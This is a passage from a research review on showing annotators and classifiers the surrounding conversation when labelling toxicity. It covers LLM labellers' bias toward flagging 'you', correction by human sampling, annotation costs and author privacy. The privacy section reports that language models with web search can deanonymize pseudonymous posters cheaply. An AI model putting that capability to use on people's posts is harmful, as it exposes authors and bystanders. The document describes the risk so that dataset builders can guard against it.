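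This result fits the arithmetic, but it has another possible explanation. Most of the context-sensitive posts looked less toxic in context, so anything that lowered Perspective's scores would have reduced its error on them, even if Perspective hadn't used the parent comment's meaning. The researchers also tried artificial parent comments, which could have tested this explanation, but they report only that the error still increased with context sensitivity.

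Anuchitanukul and colleagues trained classifiers that read the context and classifiers that didn't, and compared them on eight tests. Here are the F-scores for toxic posts on five of these tests:

| Test | Target only | Context pasted on | Best of three other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menini and colleagues' tweets | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.413 |
| Only the tweets whose labels changed | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.220 |
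| Gab conversations | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.911 |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.525 |
| Only the abuse that needed earlier posts | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.681 |

The first row gives the comparison missing from the earlier Twitter experiment. When all the labels were in-context, adding the conversation to the input improved the score by only 0.01. The paper's text reports much larger gains for the tweets, 0.14 on the full set and 0.17 on the changed ones, but its table contradicts these figures.

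Pasting the context onto the target lowered the score on seven of the eight tests. The researchers suggest that the combined text was often too long for the model, so the end was cut off. Their other designs process the context and the target separately before combining them. Picking the best of these designs for each test slightly overstates how well context would work in practice, since nobody knows in advance which design will score highest.

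The large gain in the last row is the best evidence here that a classifier can use context. Every post in that test is abusive, so precision is always 1 and recall can be calculated from the F-score as F / (2 − F). Recall rose from 39% to 52%, so the classifier found about 45 more of the 356 posts. In the full test of 5,307 posts, finding 45 more would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point. A classifier that flagged more posts regardless of context would also do better on an all-abusive test, but the small rise on the full dataset suggests that this one's gain didn't come with many more false alarms.

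Because the test contains only abuse, it can't show whether context also helps a classifier clear innocent posts.

When classifiers have too few context-dependent posts to learn from, researchers can try to generate more. Anuchitanukul's team used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write toxic conversations around harmless tweets, and labelled these tweets toxic. Adding these examples to the real training data raised the F-score from 0.413 to 0.425 on all tweets and from 0.220 to 0.264 on those whose labels had changed.

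Training only on artificial examples changed the scores more, raising the score on tweets whose labels changed with context to 0.449 but lowering the score on all tweets to 0.237. Many of these examples paired a rude reply with the label "non-toxic" or a polite one with "toxic", so the classifier may have learned to predict the opposite of what the words suggested. That helps when context changes the label but causes errors on other tweets.

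### Counter speech and news replies

Yu and colleagues used in-context labels for all their training and testing and changed only what the classifier read. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to sort Reddit comments into hate, counter speech and neutral. Adding the parent comment raised the average F-score, weighted by the size of each category, from 0.58 to 0.61. Counter speech improved most, from 0.38 to 0.44, which makes sense because counter speech responds to something in another comment.

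The abstract overstates the evidence by calling the improvement from context significant. The paper doesn't mark the rise from 0.58 to 0.61 as statistically significant. The versions it does mark also had extra training data, and it compares them with a classifier that had neither that data nor the parent comment. When both classifiers had all the extra data, the parent comment raised the score from 0.61 to 0.64, but the paper reports no significance test for that comparison. The test set had only about 713 comments, so a gain of three percentage points is about 21 comments. Still, the parent comment raised the score by two or three points in all four versions of the experiment.

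Dilution by comments whose labels stayed the same can't fully explain the small gain, because context had changed about 38% of the labels in this dataset. If the whole improvement came from those comments, accuracy on them rose by only about eight percentage points. Evidently, either the classifier used the context poorly or the labels were too noisy to learn from.

The researchers examined the mistakes that the parent comment corrected. In 48% of them, the target comment lacked the necessary information, and in 19% it was sarcastic or ironic. But the parent comment could mislead the classifier. The classifier labelled "I have lost all respect for her" as hate, probably because the writer was agreeing with a hateful comment, although the reply itself only expresses disappointment.

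Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2023) found larger gains in Argentina. For *Assessing the Impact of Contextual Information in Hate Speech Detection*, they collected 56,869 Twitter replies to newspapers' posts about articles that mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators saw the newspaper's post and the article, and labelled 15% of the replies hateful. The researchers then trained a Spanish version of BERT with three kinds of input: the reply alone, the reply with the newspaper's post, and the reply with the post and the article.

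Adding the newspaper's post raised the average F-score for hateful and non-hateful replies by 4.2 points out of 100. The full article also helped, but less than the post alone. When the classifier had to identify which characteristic a reply attacked and whether it called for action, the post raised the average from 55.1 to 61.3, although the abstract reports a gain of 5.5 points. The improvement was 17 points for hatred of criminals and prisoners and 12 for hatred of LGBTI people, but much smaller for attacks on people's appearance or politics.

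These differences suggest that the context helped by showing whom a comment was about. A reader can't tell who "they" are in a reply such as "they should all be sent away" without seeing that the headline is about prisoners. An insult about someone's weight is usually clear without the headline. The test articles weren't in the training data, so the classifier couldn't have just memorised which articles attracted hate.

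The classifier could still have learned that replies to any story about prisoners are often hateful. That would improve its average score without making it better at distinguishing the hateful replies from the others, and it might flag a sympathetic comment because of the headline above it. Pairing each reply with a different headline on the same subject would test for this. If the scores hardly changed, the classifier would be relying mostly on the subject.

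Pérez and colleagues point out that their annotators always had the full context, and argue that a classifier without context should also be trained on labels made without context. Such a classifier would show how well existing systems perform. But using the same labels for classifiers with and without context was the right way to test whether adding context to the input helps.

### Language models that mistake "you" for toxicity

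The classifiers above are all small by current standards. Researchers increasingly use LLM labellers, large language models that label posts in place of human annotators. Many researchers will soon need a new tool because Perspective stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and closes at the end of the year. A large language model can read a parent comment without retraining, so it might be an easy way to bring context into labelling.

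Yue and Vance tested seven of these models in 2026 on news comments from the Civil Comments archive. Their main dataset has 1.25 million comments in reply threads, all labelled by crowd raters who did not see the context. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, was given the same question and the same four options as the raters. It labelled 22% of the comments toxic, compared with 7.6% by the raters' majority vote.

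Many of its extra flags fell on comments that addressed someone directly. The researchers counted words such as "you" and "your" in comments that the raters had judged non-toxic, and worked out how often each labeller flagged them:

| Labeller | Comments with no such word | Comments with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
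| One crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Comments that use "you" often might also be longer or more argumentative. The pattern held among comments of similar length, and the researchers also tested the word itself by changing "you" to "they" and adjusting similar words to match. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, this change reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other deep replies raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

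This bias can create a false pattern in research about conversations. People say "you" more often as an exchange goes on. A second-person word appears in 23% of non-toxic comments at the start of a thread and in 61% of those six or more replies down. In Haiku's labels, toxicity therefore rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while in the crowd raters' labels it fell by 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" removed two thirds of the difference between the two trends.

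High overall agreement wouldn't rule out such a mistake. Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a thread. A labeller finds 80% of the toxic comments, but it also flags 5% of the non-toxic ones at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below. Its Cohen's kappa is a respectable 0.58, yet the share of comments it flags rises by 0.9 points per level, because 90% of comments are non-toxic. They calculate that on their data even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a clear fall to a clear rise in toxicity down the thread.

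### What happens when the model sees the parent

Showing Haiku the parent comment made the false trend worse, even though the parent should help a model tell that "you" is often just a normal part of replying to someone. Among replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the raters' grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself also increased the gap, as did letting it reason at length before answering.

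The parent comment also affected how the models judged replies to toxic comments. Researchers measure this connection with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share of replies to toxic comments that are toxic / share of replies to other comments that are toxic

If 6% of replies to toxic comments are toxic and 2% of other replies are, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups of replies were equally likely to be toxic.

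On the 9,903 replies that people had labelled both ways, showing the parent raised the human ratio but lowered the models' ratios:

| Labeller | Without the parent | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.70 | 0.98 |

Over-flagging helps explain why Haiku's ratio was low to begin with. Suppose a labeller flags every toxic reply in the example above, but also 20% of the harmless ones. It will flag 24.8% of replies to toxic comments and 21.6% of other replies, which reduces the ratio from 3 to 1.15.

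The further drop seems to come partly from a contrast effect. A rude reply apparently stands out more beside a polite comment than beside another rude one. In the larger dataset, Haiku caught 68% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of toxic replies to civil ones without seeing the parent comment. With the parent, it caught 69% and 73%. The contrast was stronger for Qwen, which caught 17% and 27% with the parent.

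Raters who saw the parent comment labelled only about 119 of the 9,903 replies (1.2%) toxic, so the rise in the human ratio could partly be chance. The fall in the models' ratios is better established, because it also appeared in the larger dataset for every model tested. Someone who used one of these models to study whether rudeness spreads through a conversation would therefore find a weaker effect after adding the parent comments, whereas human raters may find a stronger one.

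### Whether the raters or the models are wrong

Most of these comparisons treat human labels made without context as correct. But raters who saw each comment alone may have missed insults that only made sense as replies, so some of Haiku's apparent mistakes could be correct.

Yue and Vance have several answers to this. The bias was just as strong among comments in which no rater had found anything toxic, insulting or otherwise objectionable. Haiku flagged 8.3% of these when they had no second-person words and 42.9% when they had at least four. Raters who saw the parent comment also didn't find that toxicity rose further down a thread. Haiku's false trend was even larger when measured against these raters' labels.

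The bias also appeared on forums where annotators had read the surrounding conversation. The researchers asked Haiku about whatever those annotators had looked for, such as abuse or hate speech. On two Reddit datasets and one from Gab, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 2.9 to 5.9 percentage points more often than other harmless comments. The gap on news comments was much larger, at 16.9 points. The more specific questions may have reduced the bias, or some of the gap on news comments may come from raters who didn't see the context.

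Some of the rewritten comments also make Haiku's judgement look less mistaken. One of them, which no rater had called toxic, tells someone that they clearly ate lead paint chips as a child. Changing "you" to "they" turns an insult to a person in the discussion into a remark about somebody else. The version with "you" is more likely to drive someone out of the discussion, so it's reasonable to judge it more harshly. The researchers acknowledge that no human judged the rewritten comments. Human judgements of both versions would show how much of Haiku's reaction is a mistake.

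### Correcting a model with a sample of human labels

Yue and Vance's solution is to keep the language model but pay people to label some of the comments. Their method, Threadsafe, resembles the correction for historical newspapers that Johansen and colleagues recommend, except that it doesn't choose the sample evenly. It works in five steps:

1. Have the language model and some cheaper classifiers score every comment.
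2. Buy human labels for a small pilot sample.
3. Use these labels to train a statistical model that predicts the human label from the scores and the comment's position in the thread.
4. Buy more labels in four rounds, favouring comments that are hard to predict and have a large effect on the result, and retrain the statistical model with each round's labels.
5. Add up the predictions for all comments and correct the total using the human labels.

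For a simple count of toxic comments, the estimate is

estimate = Σ pᵢ + Σ (Zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ

The first sum covers every comment, and pᵢ is the predicted chance that people would call comment i toxic. The second covers only the comments that people labelled. Zᵢ is 1 if they called comment i toxic and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance that the method selects comment i for labelling. Dividing by πᵢ lets each labelled comment also represent similar unlabelled ones.

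Suppose a dataset has 100 deep replies and 900 other comments, and the predictions add up to 40 toxic comments among the deep replies and 60 among the others. People label half of the deep replies. The predictions for these 50 add up to 20, but people call only ten toxic, so the correction is (10 − 20) / 0.5 = −20. People also label one in 20 of the other comments, and the predictions for those turn out to be right. The estimate therefore falls from 100 toxic comments to 80.

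The method can estimate a trend in the same way by giving each comment a weight. It more often selects uncertain cases and comments near the top or bottom of a thread, which affect the trend most. For comments with equal weight, the best selection chance is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so a comment with a 50% chance of being toxic is about 3.6 times as likely to be chosen as one with a 2% chance. The estimate is right on average however bad the language model is, because each comment's chance of selection is known. A worse model only makes the estimate less precise.

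Yue and Vance tested the method by hiding the human labels and letting it retrieve a limited number of them. With 1,000 labels, the typical margin of error for the trend was 0.54 percentage points per level, small enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels it was 0.16, still too large to distinguish the raters' slight fall of 0.12 from no change. The connection between toxic comments and toxic replies was harder to measure, and it typically took 8,000 to 16,000 labels to reveal a model's error.

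The usual correction for a labeller's error rates would have increased Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The correction divides the trend by the share of toxic comments that the labeller flags minus the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. This assumes that mistakes are equally common throughout a thread, but Haiku's were more common further down.

Like the newspaper method, Threadsafe corrects totals and trends but not individual labels, and it corrects them only towards the labels the human raters would give. Researchers who want to know how people judge comments in conversation therefore have to show the raters each comment's parent.

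## What context costs and when to pay for it

Showing annotators the surrounding conversation costs money, mostly because it gives them more to read. With a fixed budget, a dataset builder has to choose between more context, more annotators and more posts. The price of reading one post is roughly

cost = words read × time per word × wage × number of annotators

### The price of reading

In the news comments that Xenos and colleagues studied, the average target has 56.5 words and the average parent 68.8. Suppose five annotators read each post at 240 words a minute and earn $15 an hour. Reading 10,000 posts would then cost:

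| What annotators see | Words per post | Hours | Cost | Compared with target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 56.5 | 196 | $2,940 | 1 |
| Parent for one post in five | 70.3 | 244 | $3,660 | 1.24 |
| Parent for every post | 125.3 | 435 | $6,530 | 2.2 |

The formula leaves out the time people spend deciding and clicking. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid six German speakers for three hours each to label TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Each person labelled about 1,100 comments, or one every ten seconds. The comments averaged 16 words, which take about four seconds to read at the speed above, leaving about six seconds for deciding and clicking. If those six seconds stay the same when the parent is shown, showing every parent multiplies the total cost by about 1.9 instead of 2.2. This is only a rough correction, because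 the researchers paid for a fixed time however fast people worked, and a parent comment may also give annotators more to think about.

Paid time per comment was much higher in the earlier rounds, at 24 seconds in the qualifying test and 18 in the pilot. A builder who budgets from a pilot may therefore overestimate the cost of the main round.

A few very long threads can also push labelling over budget. For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) collected 124,757 conversations from GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. The median conversation has 41 words and takes ten seconds to read, while the longest has 29,078 words and would take two hours.

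### Reading a whole thread once

Ljubešić and colleagues state that labelling with context costs about the same as labelling without it, and conclude that nobody should label hate speech without context. They give no timings to support the cost claim, but it is plausible for their experiment. Their annotators labelled whole YouTube threads in order, so they had already read the context for each comment by the time they reached it.

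Take a thread of ten equally long comments, each a reply to the one before:

| How the annotator works | Comments read |
|---|---|
| Labels each comment alone | 10 |
| Labels the whole thread in order | 10 |
| Labels each comment as a separate task, with its parent | 19 |
| Labels each comment as a separate task, with everything before it | 55 |

The YouTube annotators also had a video title and description to read, and they probably scrolled back sometimes, but this wouldn't come close to doubling the work.

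Labelling order matters even more when the context is long. For *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, annotators saw the ten messages before each of 14,604 Instagram messages. Labelling these in random order would mean reading up to about 160,000 messages, including context. In conversation order, an annotator would already have read most of the context for each message.

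The saving disappears if the builder wants only one label from each thread, since the annotator then reads nine comments to understand the tenth. Whole threads also give less variety for the same money. The 10,759 YouTube comments come from 100 threads, whereas 10,000 comments drawn at random from a large archive could come from thousands. The YouTube comments would therefore expose a classifier to fewer topics and kinds of quarrel.

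### Collecting threads, checking and training

Some platforms make context easy to collect. Rahman and colleagues could download entire conversations from GitHub. TikTok's research service, by contrast, provides comments and some information about each video, but not the video itself. An expert who rechecked 120 of the comments collected by Hakimi and colleagues noted that, for some of them, only the video could show whether they referred to immigrants.

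Attention checks add little work. In the main round, Hakimi and colleagues added about three test items per 100 comments, each telling the annotator which answers to choose. These items add about 3% to the work, but they only show that annotators read the target. Checking that they read the parent takes a separate question.

Comparing labels with and without context can be slow as well as expensive. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues required two separate groups of workers, the crowdsourcing company could supply only 19 people for one and 23 for the other. Without that requirement, the groups had 196 and 286 people. The small groups worked so slowly that the team gave up on labelling the same comments both ways in its larger dataset.

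Training annotators costs about the same whether they label 1,000 posts or 10,000, so it takes up a larger share of a small project's budget. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a project on how online texts treat the people and topics they mention, hired four part-time workers for eight weeks at about 20 hours a week. At $15 an hour, that comes to about $9,600, including group sessions where workers and researchers refined the definitions and discussed difficult cases.

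Improving the question may be a better first step than adding context. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten people whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and got a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.175. They then asked new annotators whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and, separately, whether it portrays these groups negatively. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 to 0.49. The change of annotators may explain some of the improvement, but adding a second question took far less work than showing everyone the videos would have.

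### Exposure to abuse

Annotators who read more of a hostile conversation also read more abuse. Suppose five people each label the same 1,000 posts, and 10% of the posts and 10% of their parents are abusive. Together, the annotators will read an abusive comment 500 times if they see only the posts, and 1,000 times if they also see every parent. Showing the parent for one post in five would reduce the total to about 600.

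Dataset builders expose annotators to even more hostility when they search for harmful posts. *ToxiREX* kept only the Reddit chains that GPT-4o classified as toxic, about 10% of the total. Most annotators then judged 45% of the comments in the test set to be possibly toxic. The question was broad (whether a comment *might* be toxic or negative), but these annotators still read far more hostility than an ordinary Reddit user would.

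*ToxiREX* let its student annotators stop at any point if the material became too much. Hakimi and colleagues warned annotators in advance and let them pause or withdraw without penalty. *Directed Social Regard* obtained separate ethics approvals because of the possible risk to workers' mental health. Permission to stop protects annotators only if they can afford to stop, so it also matters to pay them for their time instead of per label. Labelling threads in order also helps, because annotators don't have to read an abusive comment once to label it and again as context for a reply.

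### Predicting which posts need context

Most posts don't need their parent, so a builder could save money by predicting which ones do. Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to make this prediction:

1. They took the 10,000 news comments with labels from both conditions and calculated each one's context sensitivity (positive if it looked worse alone).
2. They trained BERT on 80% of the comments to predict this number from the target alone, and kept 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.
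3. They counted a test comment as context-sensitive if its true value exceeded their allowance for rater noise.
4. They checked whether these comments received higher predictions than the others.

BERT's AUC was 80.46%, where guessing would score 50%. Its AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, was 42.01%. AUPR is the average precision over all levels of recall when the comments are ranked by prediction. A random ranking scores roughly the share of comments that are context-sensitive, about 13% here. The predictor is therefore much better than chance, but many of the comments it picks won't need their parent.

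These scores give a rough idea of how much selective context would help. If the predictions for sensitive and other comments follow bell curves of the same width, the top fifth of the list would contain about 56% of the sensitive comments. A builder could then cover more than half of them with a fifth of the extra reading.

Xenos and colleagues also tried the predictor on new comments. From an archive of about two million, they took the 250 it ranked highest and another 250 at random, and had annotators judge both sets with the parent comments shown. Of the predictor's choices, 99 (39.6%) were context-sensitive, compared with 43 (17.2%) of the random comments. At those rates, finding 100 context-sensitive comments would require labelling about 250 of the predictor's choices or 580 random ones. Annotators also said the parent had helped them more often for the predictor's choices than for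 the random comments.

But random selection is a weak baseline, because almost all random comments are plainly harmless and would be labelled that way without context. Choosing comments that look a little rude might work nearly as well as choosing those that split opinion. Rater noise is also highest on comments that split opinion, and it may account for some of the 99.

The predictor's most serious weakness is that it misses harm that shows only in context. The test counts a comment as context-sensitive only if it looked worse alone, so a comment that looked worse beside its parent counts as not context-sensitive. The test would mark a predictor correct for giving "A brick is more effective" a low score, although the reply endorses violence when read with its parent. Adding the parent's text in a simple way didn't improve the predictions. Using the predictor to decide which comments to show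 with context would clear more innocent comments but miss much of the hidden abuse.

### Why rare cases stay expensive

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, a random sample would need about 34,500 tweets to include 100 hateful ones. Having three annotators label each tweet would take more than 100,000 judgements. If only one hateful tweet in 20 depended on context, finding 100 of those would require a sample of about 690,000 tweets.

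Classifiers can reduce the number of tweets that people must check to find hateful ones. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best classifiers scored highest. In the sample of 34,500, a dataset builder could therefore find about 50 hateful tweets by checking the top 1,100. The other 50 would be scattered among 33,400 tweets, or one in every 670. Hate that depends on context is probably more common in that second group, because the classifiers scored each tweet's text alone. Checking only the top-scored tweets is thus likely to miss many of the posts that a contextual dataset most needs.

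### Whether experience replaces context

Annotators might need less context as they get to know a forum. For *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018), annotators labelled about 10,000 sentences in ten batches. They saw all of a post's sentences together and could open earlier posts if needed. They did so for 22.7% of the sentences they labelled hateful and 8.0% of the others, usually to work out unfamiliar slang or find out whom a remark was about. They opened earlier posts less often as the project went on, which the researchers attribute to learning.

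Learning is a reasonable explanation for slang, since an annotator who has looked up a coded term once will recognise it next time. It's a less convincing explanation when the annotator has to work out whom a remark is about. One writer says that "they" still need to feed and educate themselves, and the thread shows that "they" means people of African origin. After thousands of similar posts, an annotator might assume this without checking. They would often be right on this forum, but would also mislabel a harmless remark about somebody's teenage sons.

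Annotators may also have become tired of opening threads. De Gibert and colleagues report agreement only for the first two batches (Fleiss' kappa of 0.607, then 0.632), so we can't tell from their figures whether annotators were learning or falling into a habit. They also changed the guidelines between those batches, which may have made some sentences easier to label.

A builder could test this by showing annotators the full thread for a random sample of items from late in the project, then comparing those labels with the ones given when annotators chose whether to view the thread. If the labels differed no more often than at the start of the project, annotators would have learned when they could do without the thread. If they differed more often, that would suggest annotators were skipping threads they needed to read.

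### More annotators or more context

Extra annotators reduce random mistakes, such as misreading a word or clicking the wrong button. They can't correct a mistake that most of them make for the same reason. Suppose each annotator is wrong about 20% of posts, independently of the others. The majority of three is then wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

and the majority of seven with probability 0.033. But suppose 80% of people misjudge "Keep the hell out" when they can't see the question about the film. A majority of three will get it wrong 90% of the time, and a majority of seven 97% of the time.

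Now take 1,000 posts, 50 of which mislead people in this way unless they see the parent. The second column gives the reading time per post, counting one annotator reading one target as 1:

| Design | Reading | Errors on 950 ordinary posts | Errors on 50 context-dependent posts | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 annotators, no parents | 3.0 | 99 | 45 | 144 |
| 7 annotators, no parents | 7.0 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
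| 3 annotators, every parent | 6.7 | 99 | 5 | 104 |
| 5 annotators, parents for one post in five | 6.2 | 55 | 22 | 77 |

The last row assumes that a predictor picks out 28 of the 50 context-dependent posts, in line with the rough estimate above. That design has the fewest errors and costs less than the two above it.

Seven annotators without context make fewer mistakes overall than three with it, for about the same money, but this depends on how careful the annotators are. If each were wrong only 10% of the time on ordinary posts, the seven would make about 51 errors, and three who saw every parent post would make about 28.

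The total also counts random and shared mistakes equally, though they affect a classifier differently. Random mistakes fall in both directions, so a classifier trained on enough posts can partly average them out. The 48 shared mistakes could all push it towards the same error, such as labelling people who object to hate as hateful. A builder who cares about those posts should buy context even where extra votes would leave fewer mistakes in total.

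### Letting a language model choose what people read

Language models also make the same mistakes as one another. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a working system in which a model labels videos and people check its low-confidence labels. Its developers considered using two or three models to save more labour, but the extra models often gave the same label as the first.

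Rahman and colleagues measured this problem on 898 GitHub conversations that people had already labelled. Ministral, a small language model, got about 78 of them wrong. A second model, Qwen, disagreed with Ministral on 87 conversations, but Ministral was wrong in only about four of these. Both models made the same mistake on the other 74 or so of Ministral's errors. Low stated confidence from Ministral identified only 14% of its errors.

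They had more success with a program that flags conversations the model is likely to mislabel. Ministral gives each conversation a label and eight scores for features such as escalation and subtle criticism. The program learned from the 898 conversations which combinations of scores tend to accompany a wrong label. In testing, it found 69% of the errors by flagging about 9% of conversations.

Rahman and colleagues then applied the method to all 124,757 conversations and sent 1,874 (1.5%) to two reviewers, who changed 169 labels. Reading them took about 16 person-hours, or half a minute per conversation. At that speed, reading all the conversations would have taken more than 1,000 person-hours.

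The reviewers checked 5,000 conversations that the program hadn't flagged and found 11 errors. From this, the researchers estimate that 129 errors remain and that 99.90% of the labels are correct. Calling every conversation non-toxic would already be about 99.2% accurate, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. By the same estimate, the program caught only 57% of the model's errors. About 100 toxic conversations would still be labelled non-toxic, compared with 946 labelled toxic, although the sample is consistent with about 30 to 260. The reviewers could also see the model's answer and explanation, which may have made them less likely to notice its mistakes.

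Even so, this is a good way to use context, because people read whole conversations only where the model is most likely to be wrong. Builders should still send reviewers a random sample of unflagged items, preferably without the model's answer, to estimate how many errors the flagging misses.

Choosing items by low confidence is riskier, especially for classifiers trained on a language model's labels. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on people's labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their mistakes, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A system that sent only low-confidence cases to people would therefore miss more mistakes if it had been trained on a language model's labels.

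Machine labels made without context are cheap. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, while human labels for 3,800 cost $316. The larger set of machine labels produced the better classifier on three of the four base models that Hakimi and colleagues tried. But neither GPT-5.2 nor the human annotators saw the videos, and that includes the people who labelled the test comments. If they all misread a comment because they hadn't seen the video, the test would count the shared mistake as correct. Someone who saves $288 on training labels could spend it on a smaller test set whose annotators watch the videos first.

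## The privacy of authors and of the people around them

Context also makes the people in a dataset easier to identify, including people whose posts nobody meant to study. For example, a trainee on a forum for teachers might write, "First week at the island school and I'm already behind," and someone might reply, "You'll be lucky to last until Easter." The reply is probably sympathetic if another trainee wrote it, but it could be a threat if it came from the head teacher who decides whether the first trainee stays. Annotators need the parent comment and the replier's role to tell the difference, but both also help to reveal who wrote the reply.

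### Narrowing a forum to one person

Suppose the forum has 400,000 members, and the dataset stores the reply with its context. Someone who wants to find the writer can use one detail after another:

| What the record reveals about the writer | Members who still fit |
|---|---|
| Belongs to the teachers' forum | 400,000 |
| Commented on 16 March 2026 | 8,000 |
| Is a head teacher | 240 |
| Joined a discussion about rural schools | 12 |
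| Works at a school on an island | 1 |

The forum has about 12,000 head teachers, so the role alone does little to identify her. Together, though, the details fit only one person, and the school's website probably lists her name. They also expose the trainee, because a small school is unlikely to have two newcomers in the same week. The researchers sampled only the head teacher's reply, but anyone who reads their dataset can now learn that the trainee was struggling.

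Anyone with the exact text can skip these steps, since a search for either sentence may bring up the thread. In at least one real case, a journalist searched for a tweet quoted in a research paper and contacted the tweet's author, who hadn't known about the study.

A dataset adds less to the risk while the thread is still online, because anyone can read the thread. But a dataset can outlast the thread, and it may attach a label such as "hateful" to somebody's words. It also puts thousands of records in one file, which makes it easier to identify many people at once.

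### Searching has become cheap

Until recently, identifying a pseudonymous user could take a skilled person hours. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do it. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A model with web search correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so trying this on a dataset of 10,000 authors would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

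These users were probably easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide. The model also had a summary of each person's posts, whereas a dataset may contain only one comment per author. People are much easier to identify when more of their text is available. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3.1% of the users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with at least ten. An author's earlier posts, which help classifiers detect sarcasm, are therefore among the riskiest kinds of context to store.

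Removing names from a detailed text may not keep people anonymous. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific published works. Identification can also happen by accident. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when its stated task was harmless. A researcher who lets an LLM labeller search the web for unfamiliar slang could therefore find the name of the post's author in the explanation of a label.

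### Annotators, recipients and the public

Annotators usually see a text for less than a minute, but one of them may still recognise the people in it. A team that uses an LLM labeller also shows the text to the company that runs the model. *ToxiREX* covered usernames with coloured boxes for its human annotators, but its template for sending threads to GPT-4o has slots for each author's name and posting time. If the team filled in real usernames, it sent OpenAI the names it had hidden from its annotators.

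Recipients of a dataset can keep it for years and combine it with other data. But the dataset's builder can check who the recipients are before giving them a copy, and make them sign an agreement not to identify anyone. A public download has no such control, and even when a dataset is restricted, the paper that describes it can reveal some of its contents. *ToxiREX* is on GitHub, and its paper prints a ten-comment argument word for word, under the title of the original post. In the last comment, one user suggests that the other may be homophobic.

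Yu and colleagues used placeholders for usernames, but they also quote comments exactly and released them with their parent comments. Each pair involves two people, because the researchers left out pairs in which one person wrote both comments. Neither the placeholders nor the coloured boxes would stop someone from searching for the text.

### What authors expect, and whether they could consent

In July 2016, researchers surveyed 268 people with public Twitter accounts, nearly all of them in the United States. Of these, 61% hadn't known that researchers use tweets, and 65% thought researchers shouldn't be able to do so without permission. How comfortable people felt depended on the details:

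| How researchers might use one of your tweets | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Without any of your profile information | 20% |
| With your public profile information, such as location and username | 55% |
| Among millions of other tweets | 21% |
| Among a few dozen other tweets | 47% |
| After you had deleted it | 64% |

Adding context metadata to a tweet can move it from the first row towards the second. The respondents were crowd workers, who may be more relaxed about research than most people. *Privacy in Public?* (2023) cites later studies that also found users generally uncomfortable with undeclared research on their posts. Michael Zimmer, who studies research ethics, argued in 2010 that people who let the public read their tweets don't necessarily agree to let researchers collect and analyse them.

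Getting permission from everyone in a thread would be difficult. If a university researcher asked, 53% of respondents would allow the use of a tweet, 14% would refuse and the rest said it would depend. If threads had five participants who decided independently, all five would agree in about 4% of threads, or 48% if everyone who said "it depends" agreed. People who had written something abusive would probably refuse more often, which would leave a dataset of unusually polite conversations.

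Telling authors about the research and letting them opt out would lose fewer threads. If one person refuses, the builder can keep the rest of the conversation and replace that person's comment with a note that it is missing. But if the missing comment is the parent of the post being labelled, annotators may be no better off than without context.

### Religion, sexuality and health

Identity fields pose the hardest privacy problem. A slur may be harmless from a gay author and abusive from an outsider, so recording that the author is gay can determine the right label. It can also reveal the author's sexuality to their family or employer, or to the police in a country where same-sex relationships are illegal.

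Deleting the field that records an author's identity may not hide that identity. If the guidelines count an anti-gay slur as harmless only when the author is gay, a "harmless" label on a post containing the slur shows that the annotators thought its author was gay. Collecting two labels for each post, one assuming an in-group author and one assuming an outside author, avoids this, as Chance and colleagues did.

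Other people's comments can also reveal sensitive information. "How did the chemo go?" suggests that the person it addresses has had cancer, even if that person has never mentioned it in public. A program that removes names would leave the question unchanged.

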